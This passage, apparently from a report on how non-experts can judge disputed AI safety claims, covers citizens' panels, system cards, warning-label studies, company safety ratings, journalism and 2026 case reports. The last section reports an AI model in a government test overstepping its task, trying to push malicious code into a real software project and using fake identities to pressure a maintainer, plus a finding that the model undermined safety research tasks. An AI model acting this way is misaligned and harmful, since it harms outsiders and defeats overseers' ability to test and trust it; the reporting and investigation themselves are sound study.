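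Someone else might move several items between the first two columns, but the last would still be nearly empty. One of the two technical judgements is the Belgian panel's view that deepfakes deserve a high-risk rating under EU law. This depends partly on how much harm deepfakes do and partly on how much is acceptable. The other is EPFL's proposal for a label, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature, that would prove a human had created a work. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the proposal doesn't address the possibility that the signer used an AI to make it.

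None of the 40 items is a judgment on whether a company's claim about a particular model is true. Nobody asked the members to judge such a claim, so we can infer little from this about whether they could have.

A debate in Snohomish shows how a value choice can depend on a technical one. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. Members were entitled to decide how many mistakes the county should tolerate, but an overall error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. If 50 of every 1,000 emergency calls concern a heart attack, a tool that misses every heart attack but gets everything else right has an error rate of 5% and would pass under either limit.

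Some members apparently saw this kind of problem. Al Hleileh, a chief executive who spoke to the assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that members had asked whether AI systems could be wrong "specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate". This is one speaker's recollection, but the question is better than many people would ask about a benchmark score in a system card.

The panels mostly proposed that someone independent should answer technical questions. Snohomish's members wanted an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to rate each system's risk and plan audits. The Swiss assembly wanted an independent audit body. Li and colleagues found that few people mention auditors or oversight boards when asked who should deal with AI's harms, so the members may have got the idea from their speakers, or from having to write rules that someone could apply. Leaving technical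 questions to auditors makes sense if the auditors are good, but someone has to choose them.

Members could also recognise when they didn't know enough. The Belgian panel added a disclaimer to its message on the economy, saying it had not reached a fully developed vision, and one member thought the panel knew too little to include the economy as a separate item. This is only anecdotal evidence about calibration, but few of the other studies let people say that a question is beyond them and explain why.

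### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

A panel has only a few dozen members, but Oregon has a way to pass on some of what they learn. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* describes the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a random sample of registered voters, balanced by demographic traits, spends four or five days examining a ballot measure (a proposal put to the whole electorate). The panel hears from campaigners on both sides and from neutral experts, then writes a guide for voters with the key facts and the most important arguments for and against. Oregon has adopted the process into law, and others have tried it in several US states, Switzerland and Finland.

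Researchers have tested whether the panel's statement helps people who were not on the panel. Democracy Fund describes an online experiment from the last weeks before an election in which some voters saw the statement and others saw nothing. All of them then judged whether ten factual claims about the measure were true or false. People who read the statement learned more than those who saw nothing, and also more than people who read other parts of the official voters' guide. The second comparison is more informative because almost any relevant text should help more than reading nothing.

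*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* pools experiments on 13 panel reviews held between 2010 and 2018, covering 10,872 voters and 82 factual claims, with about six answers per voter. Reading the panel's guide increased voters' knowledge, especially among those with more faith in deliberation. Voters showed little sign of accepting only the facts that suited their side. This is encouraging because, in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues on climate authors, people's values strongly affected which experts they trusted. Voters may be less suspicious of a panel of other voters than of an expert, but the experiments were on different subjects and did not compare the two.

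The guide can also affect votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018) found in an online experiment that reading a panel's statement changed voters' knowledge, how they intended to vote and how they weighed competing values. A telephone survey found a similar link between using the statement and voting choices, but some of its other results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence of cause because voters chose whether to read the statement.

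These experiments are the best evidence that a lay panel can inform a much larger public. But the text of a ballot measure is public, and a panel can usually find out what the measure would change and ask both sides what it is likely to cost. A similar panel on the Fable 5 dispute would probably have lacked the most important evidence, but it could still have told the public which documents it had asked for and who had refused to supply them. That would have been useful, and people could have checked it without technical training.

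### Lafont's objection and the replies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels power over everyone else. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her as writing that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." A panel starts out as a small copy of the public, but the hearings change its members' minds. If 8 of 20 members support a rule at the start and 14 support it at the end, the panel no longer mirrors the public, and other citizens haven't heard whatever persuaded the six who switched. To accept the verdict, those citizens would have to defer blindly to strangers they didn't elect and can't vote out, which Lafont thinks is incompatible with self-government.

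*Empowered Mini-Publics* (Lee, 2024) discusses the objection as it applies to panels whose decisions are binding. None of the four AI panels could make binding decisions, and Oregon's voters are free to ignore the guide. But people can also defer blindly to advice. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference, and believing a panel's facts without checking them is presumably close to the informational kind.

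Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, gives two replies. The first is that voters who know little about an issue already rely on shortcuts, such as their party's position, and would do better to defer to people like themselves who have studied it. The second is that people who read a panel's statement can use what they learn to make up their own minds, rather than defer to its verdict.

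The Oregon experiments support the second reply, because readers gained knowledge and not just a recommendation to copy. They did take their facts from the panel, but people learn most facts from others. Goldman's harder question is whether a layperson has good reasons to trust this particular source. There are some good reasons, since members chosen by lot usually have no product to sell or theory to defend, and in Oregon they hear both sides. However, a panel's factual findings can't be much better than its evidence. If every expert it hears relies on one company's tests, the panel's agreement adds little support to the company's claim.

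When panels judge safety claims, Lafont's objection is strongest on the question of how much risk is acceptable, which is also the question panels seem best suited to answer. Most people have to rely on someone else to check how often a safeguard fails, but they can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. If the answer of forty strangers became binding, everyone else would lose a say in something they were competent to decide. A panel mostly avoids this problem if it publishes its findings and reasons and leaves the decision to voters or their representatives.

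As with deliberative polls, it matters who pays for a panel. According to Scholars Strategy Network, each review in Oregon depends on private funding, while a bill in Massachusetts proposed state funding.

### Volunteers, controls and who writes the evaluation

Assemblies begin with a random draw, but most of the people who get a letter don't reply. The organisers of the EPFL assembly wrote to 7,000 addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Only 177 people, or 2.5% of those contacted, were willing and able to attend for four days. Among these volunteers, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who had completed the questionnaire, and fewer placed themselves on the political right (7% against 11%). The final selection reduced the political gap and lowered the university-educated share to 37.5%, below that of the questionnaire respondents. The selection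 could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as patience with long meetings. The 734 respondents were probably unusual too, since the EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI. In Belgium, 7.2% of the 16,200 people invited volunteered.

None of the published results from the four panels compares members with similar people who did not take part. The Belgian and Swiss members came to see AI more favourably, as participants in Meta's deliberative polls did. The hearings may have caused this, but so could the news, the demonstrations or the enjoyment of spending several weekends with the organisers. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union nevertheless concludes that its figures "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels". It warns against generalising to other people, but the cause of the change is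 unknown even among the members.

The organisers of the Belgian panel and the Swiss assembly wrote the main reports on them. Petit and Oleart, who observed the Belgian sessions, give a second account of that panel. They report that members got no initial briefing but were given a list of books, films and television series, including books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", by which they mean that the panel made existing policy look like the public's choice.

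Petit and Oleart are critics of such panels, and the members' text is less obedient than their account suggests. It says that EU law underrates deepfakes, calls the dominance of a few AI companies unsustainable, and raises the ideas of taxing AI profits and paying everyone a basic income. But Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend because they worried that members had become too critical of AI. The official report gives the rise in trust without mentioning the change, so someone who read only that report could easily credit the whole rise to deliberation.

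## Tests of summaries, ratings and other expert translation

Oregon voters learned more about ballot measures when they read a short guide by a panel that had studied the measures, so a good summary can help people who did none of the studying. Expert translation applies the same idea to technical evidence by having someone who understands it turn it into a card, a warning, a grade or a news story. The people who design these formats mostly ask whether readers like them. Few studies have tried to answer the harder question of whether readers judge any better afterwards.

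### Cards, labels and warnings

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It condenses the long report that an organisation might write about an AI system's effects into a card listing the system's purpose, its risk level under EU law, its benefits, its risks and what the operator does about them, the data it uses, and where to complain.

The researchers tested the card on 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one invented supermarket system and a full report about another. One system let shoppers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, members of the public wrote an email to the operator, either asking for the system to be removed or thanking the operator, and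 gave their reasons. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee instead. Two of the researchers scored every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used, and their ratings agreed 85% of the time.

| | Average score with report | Average score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
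| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The change of format had a large benefit. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the report, and wrote them faster.

But the scores measure how well people used a document, not whether they judged correctly. Emails earned credit for discussing risks and mitigations, and the card lists both under clear headings, so someone who copied an item from each section would have done well. A writer could earn full marks for accepting or rejecting either system. That is reasonable when the decision depends on values, but it means no decision could be marked wrong. The cards were also all accurate, because the researchers wrote them. In practice the operator would probably write the card, and readers would need to notice when it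 left out a serious risk. One developer did suspect that "there may be something missing in the big picture". A test of judgment would include cards for well-tested and badly tested systems and check whether readers could tell them apart.

Bogucka and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Their lower trust may have been sensible. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people said they valued simple AI labels like those on food and appliances. The researchers recruited them through social media, which probably attracted people who already liked the idea, and their opinions can't show whether a label improves anyone's decisions.

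Warnings are the shortest kind of translation, and they have been tested more strictly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

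The plain "this is AI" banner made no measurable difference. The two explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not significantly change how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

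The contrast is smaller than it sounds. The explicit banners reduced people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having, and the plausible range for the effect on people's sense of being in the right reached about 0.20. So the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning halved the effect of a chatbot arguing about politics. People may find it easier to discount political arguments than compliments. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't include an honest chatbot either, so it isn't clear whether the banners would also make people discount good advice.

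*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire by making a source look honest. In this small exploratory study, 52 people rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for people who saw one, so the question can't have been a good measure of influence. The evidence that disclaimers increase confidence comes from written comments, including one from a person who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

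The idea is still plausible, and it matters for system cards. A company that describes its model's lapses at length may well seem more candid, and readers may then trust its overall verdict more than the lapses justify. Todkar's study gives a reason to test for this effect, but hardly any evidence that it is common.

### How readable system cards are

System cards have become very long. In *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), Workroom Productions counted 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, and more than 300 in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), developers also follow no common format, which makes it hard to compare different companies' cards.

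Nobody seems to have measured how readable these cards are or how much of them non-specialists understand. The nearest evidence is about research papers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applies 15 readability formulas to decades of papers and finds that, by every formula, machine learning writing has become harder to read, with readability falling faster since 2020. System cards use much of the same vocabulary, so they would probably score badly too.

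A good score wouldn't prove much, though. The best-known of the formulas, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Text that scores near 25 is very difficult, and text that scores near 10 requires doctorate-level reading skills. An invented sentence from a company's summary, "Testers found no way to break the safeguards," has 8 words and 10 syllables and scores about 93, which is extremely easy. Adding the fact a reader most needs, "but most of them attacked a different model," lowers the score to about 74. A company that edited its summary to improve the score would have a reason to delete that fact.

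Another approach is to leave the technical results unchanged and add the context that readers lack. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that does this for 101,843 benchmark results on 5,816 models. The website shows who reported each result, whether anyone else has reported the same test, and what information is missing. It also has a separate display for readers who aren't researchers.

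In their audit, 98.2% of model and benchmark pairings had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. And 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A layperson who can't follow a benchmark can still understand that only the company selling the model reported the score. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about the design. Those interviews help make the tool useful to professionals, but they don't show that laypeople would read its signals correctly.

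Laypeople can also rely on someone else to read the whole system card. While Fable 5 was switched off, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared its card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It also highlights a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. The system card includes this finding, but quietly and under a reassuring headline, according to Simula.

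This is the kind of specific, plainly worded criticism that helped mock jurors, but it also leaves out the underlying rates, which Simula's short article doesn't give. A sevenfold rise could be from 1 task in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, or from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as absolute frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as comparisons. Simula also found that OpenAI's documentation described similar declines, and that Anthropic disclosed more than its rivals about some matters. A reader who remembered only "seven times" would judge Anthropic too harshly relative to its competitors.

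### How outside experts score companies

A grade is easier to remember than a summary. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own public documents, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

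Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, because two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half of the answers. The raters disagreed on about seven questions per company, which the whole team settled by discussion. OpenAI finished three questions ahead of fourth-placed Microsoft, so the order at the top could easily have been different with other raters. The 21-question gap between OpenAI and Apple is much harder to attribute to the choice of raters.

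Some of the points also mean little. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them didn't make models that produce either, and most of that half got full credit anyway. None of the 16 got the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, abilities, limits and impact, which they had promised to support.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The summary at the start of the paper gives the average score as 17%, but a later passage gives 22.9%. A patient layperson can work out which is wrong without knowing anything about AI. There were three questions on this commitment, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none and no company earned all three, so the other five earned at most 10 points between them, or 20.8%.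 The 22.9% figure is therefore impossible. This check requires details that a headline figure leaves out.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Safety frameworks are policies in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it did not mention the criterion. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them.

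The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The order at the top depends on the weighting. If governance had been left out of the scoring, OpenAI would have led Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

Stelling and colleagues do not report how often the scorers agreed. One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored governance, and two others reviewed the results. The paper publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can examine any of them. It also discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

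The broadest ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts studied the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area they knew about, deciding for themselves how much to weigh each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade.

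| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | F (0.65) |

(The numbers in the last column are on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.)

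Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because the first measures the company against a short list of loosely worded promises and the second against the standards of the nuclear industry. But someone who saw only one score could form a very different opinion of the company from someone who saw only the other.

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they agreed. An average of C could mean that everyone chose C, or that half chose A− and half chose D−. Readers who see only the letters also can't tell how close some results were. OpenAI got 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.30. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, raising three or four of their 42 grades by one step would have been enough. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so readers saw its grade fall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities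 grow* (2026) reported a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI's score was closer to a C+ than to Google DeepMind's score.

All three ratings depend heavily on what companies publish and promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get credit for having a danger threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model. They also cite xAI, which promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute goes further than the others by including safety benchmarks, reported incidents and news coverage, but it says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Ratings can also be too low, since a company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would have received no credit for it from Wang and colleagues.

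A company's grade therefore can't settle a dispute about a model. Evidence collection for the July index ended on 3 June, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5, but even a later cutoff would not have helped much, because a C+ for the company doesn't show how easily someone could remove one model's safeguards.

Grades also mix facts with values. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A reader who opposes such a ban might count an endorsement against a company, but can't remove its effect from the letter grade.

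Ratings are more useful for claims about conduct, because the raters do patient work that few laypeople would do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new documents. Stelling and colleagues found similar changes, and warn that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat when a company doesn't explain the change.

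These ratings may also reach the public mainly through organised groups. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that rated technology companies on their respect for users' rights. The study found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. That is useful, but it is different from helping individual readers judge a claim. Researchers could show people a company's grade before asking them to judge some of its past claims, then check whether their discernment improved or they just believed everything from companies with better grades.

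### Summaries of expert opinion

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of AI in general, rather than comparing companies as a rating does. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries and international organisations back it. The second edition came out in February 2026. The report describes where experts disagree, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it mostly keeps the estimate of a risk separate from what to do about it.

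This is close to the authoritative account of the state of a field that Anderson wanted citizens to consult. A layperson can learn from it, for instance, whether safeguards like Fable 5's usually hold. But it takes many months to write, and it depends on companies for much of its evidence about the newest models.

Reports by large expert panels also tend to be hard to read. *ClimateCause* (2026) examines statements about causes and effects from the reports of the UN's climate panel. Most of the statements required a college reading level, and half were very or extremely difficult by the Flesch formula. Statements about causes may be harder to read than the rest of the text. Still, the panel has been summarising climate science for governments since 1990, and most people learn of its findings from someone else's summary.

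The shortest summary of expert opinion is a sentence saying how many experts agree. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments that told people about a scientific consensus, mostly on climate change and genetically modified food. A single message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs towards the scientific view by only 0.12.

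There was a consensus to report on those subjects, but experts disagree about AI risk, so a message of this kind can easily mislead. In a 2023 exercise between people who disagreed about AI, one side put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, which neither side believed. "Some experts think the risk is as high as 20%" and "some experts think it is close to zero" would both be true, but they would leave an audience with different impressions. An honest message would give both figures and say that weeks of argument had not produced agreement. It would, and should, be less persuasive than a consensus message because the evidence is weaker.

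Many people now get plain-language summaries of technical papers from chatbots. These summaries are usually easier to read than the originals, but they can be too sweeping. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined thousands of chatbot summaries of scientific texts and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high as in summaries written by people. A typical change is from "the treatment worked in this trial" to "the treatment works". The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may overgeneralise less.

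The same slip would badly distort a safety claim. "Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" could become "the model can't be jailbroken", which is simpler but false. Summaries are most likely to drop the details a reader needs to decide how much weight to give the result, such as who did the testing, on which model and for how long. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarize a safety claim should ask for those details specifically, and would be wise to avoid a chatbot made by the company whose claim is in dispute.

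### How journalists choose their experts

Most people hear about disputed claims from the news, so journalists are probably the most important translators. The science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) reviews research on how they translate expert claims in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute. Journalists often can't judge what an expert tells them, so they face the same problem as their readers. Quoting the expert lets them pass on a claim without verifying it, because the expert takes responsibility for it.

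Journalists rely heavily on experts. In a study of news in nine countries, experts made up 26% of the sources in online media, 19% in print and 10% on television. Danish newspapers quoted researchers about seven times as often in 2001 as in 1961, and increasingly asked them to comment on events rather than explain their own findings.

Journalists choose experts for their knowledge, but also because they are available at short notice, speak well and will state a clear opinion. Danish research suggests that some journalists want an expert to support a conclusion they have already reached, and can ring someone else if the first one won't. In German coverage of COVID-19, journalists still tended to choose scientists with strong expertise in the crisis. But Time describes recent cases in Britain in which national newspapers quoted "experts" who had false credentials or did not exist.

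Two of these habits are especially unhelpful in a dispute about AI safety. Journalists prefer experts with clear opinions, which filters out those who say the evidence is insufficient, and on 12 June that was probably the most accurate thing an expert could have said about Fable 5. Journalists are also more likely to choose an expert whom other journalists have already quoted, so a reader may see the same person in five outlets and assume there are five separate sources.

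Quoting both sides, as journalists are usually advised to do, doesn't solve the problem, because it can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Time recounts how tobacco companies took advantage of this practice by supplying experts who said the dangers of smoking were unproven, so that reporters gave both cases equal space. To give the stronger case more space, a journalist has to know which one it is, and in a new dispute no outsider has been able to establish that.

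Sources can also determine who can comment as an expert. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, which made her one of the few outsiders whom reporters could usefully ask about it.

Journalists can't remove this difficulty, but when they quote an expert on a disputed claim, they can tell readers in a sentence or two what the expert has read, who supplied it and what the expert hasn't been able to see. Readers don't need any training to use that information.

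## Case reports of disputed claims and how far outsiders could settle them

Knowing what an expert has read helps only if someone outside the company has read the evidence. In four cases from 2026, outsiders' access to the evidence ranged from complete to almost none. The cases concern a mathematical result, an accident during testing, a risk rating and a group of lawsuits.

### Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography

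Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two of the US standards for it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November, rumours spread online that AI companies had found ways to break encryption. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances, and that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. At that point, a layperson could reasonably conclude very little about whether the rumours were true.

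On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, with computer-checked proofs. The company said there was no real-world risk to today's security, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. A day later the security firm Trail of Bits said in a plain question-and-answer guide, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its standards.

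A proven attack can still be harmless. The new attack's running time grows roughly as n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and c is a constant. This is much slower than exponential growth, so the attack must beat an exponential one once n is large enough, but that may require a very large n. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(100 × log₂ n), which equals 2^(100 × (log₂ n)²).

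| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^6,400 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^14,400 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^25,600 steps |

The new attack is faster only when n is above about 48,000. Both real standards keep n at 256, and their stronger versions use more blocks. CIRG estimated, with some help from AI models, that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions.

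Few laypeople could follow this, but they didn't have to. The computer check made it very likely that the theorem was right, though cryptographers had to explain what it meant for encryption in use. CIRG lists 21 members, nearly all of them at universities. Anthropic chose which of them saw the results early, and lattice specialists may be biased in favor of lattices. But the papers were public, so if the panel was wrong, any other cryptographer could have shown it. NIST's confidence is probably weaker evidence than its official status suggests, because NIST was judging its own standards.

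By 1 December a layperson could therefore be quite sure that Anthropic's attack had not broken the standards. It is less certain that the standards will hold up for many years, since CIRG expects the attack to improve. The verdict also took longer than it seems, because Anthropic had shared the results with several members on 16 November, which gave them two weeks to study the work. The claim was also hardly contested compared with those in the other cases, because the alarm came mainly from rumours and not from experts who had read the papers.

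### Unpublished findings from the same week

On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the officials as saying these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The officials did not say which encryption was affected.

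Experts had to guess which cryptographic methods were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, worked from the NSA's advice on which methods to replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026) collected other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advice. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

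NIST's statement could easily mislead a layperson, who might read only the headline and take it as reassurance about all encryption. NIST expresses confidence with regard to the research that "Anthropic reported" and NIST's own post-quantum standards, and Soghoian thinks the statement doesn't address the private disclosures at all.

Many of the same experts were available to assess both sets of findings, in the same week and on closely related subjects. They could give a firm verdict on the published results but only informed guesses about the secret ones. The secrecy may be justified, but a layperson can't check that either. The sensible response was to install updates and otherwise wait.

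### Mythos 5 and the UK government's test

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking challenge when Mythos 5 went beyond it and targeted real people. The model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. AISI discovered this on 28 July and made it public a week later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure for Mythos 5 alone: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Both figures are correct. The first is lower because it includes models that mostly took no such action, so a reader who wants to know about Mythos 5 needs the second.

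A layperson could be confident on 4 August about what had happened, because the software platform GitHub confirmed that some of the model's actions had broken its rules and Anthropic did not deny the account. AISI also admitted its own mistakes, which an organisation inventing a story would be unlikely to do. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards, and in some runs it had set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed there was no legitimate solution. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), drew attention to the test rather than the model by mentioning the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate" AI agents. By October, Anthropic was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake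 Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

It was much harder to find out why the model had done it. Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of the exercise. If it believed they were simulated people, its conduct looks more like a serious mistake than a willingness to harm anyone. In August, AISI could not say how far the model had believed this.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested this explanation. The researchers restarted the model in a simulation from a point just before the attack and edited the summary it used to keep track of its work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when it resumed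 the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 added. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad arguments for whatever conclusion let it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But they call their evidence about the cause indirect, because they lacked details of the model's training and relied heavily on what the model wrote.

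They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic claimed at launch that the two models showed similarly little misaligned behaviour. The results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of that claim, but they don't refute it, because the models could be alike on average and still differ greatly on hacking tasks with the safeguards off. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of space to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

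AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, twelve weeks after the discovery. The two accounts are not fully independent because the teams shared and discussed their findings. Only a few researchers in each organisation could read the full transcripts. AISI is giving METR, the research group that tested Mythos 5 before its launch, access for an independent review. The terms of that access will affect what the review can find. For some separate incidents, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation in which METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and staff could share confidential information, terms that let an investigator look for problems nobody has reported.

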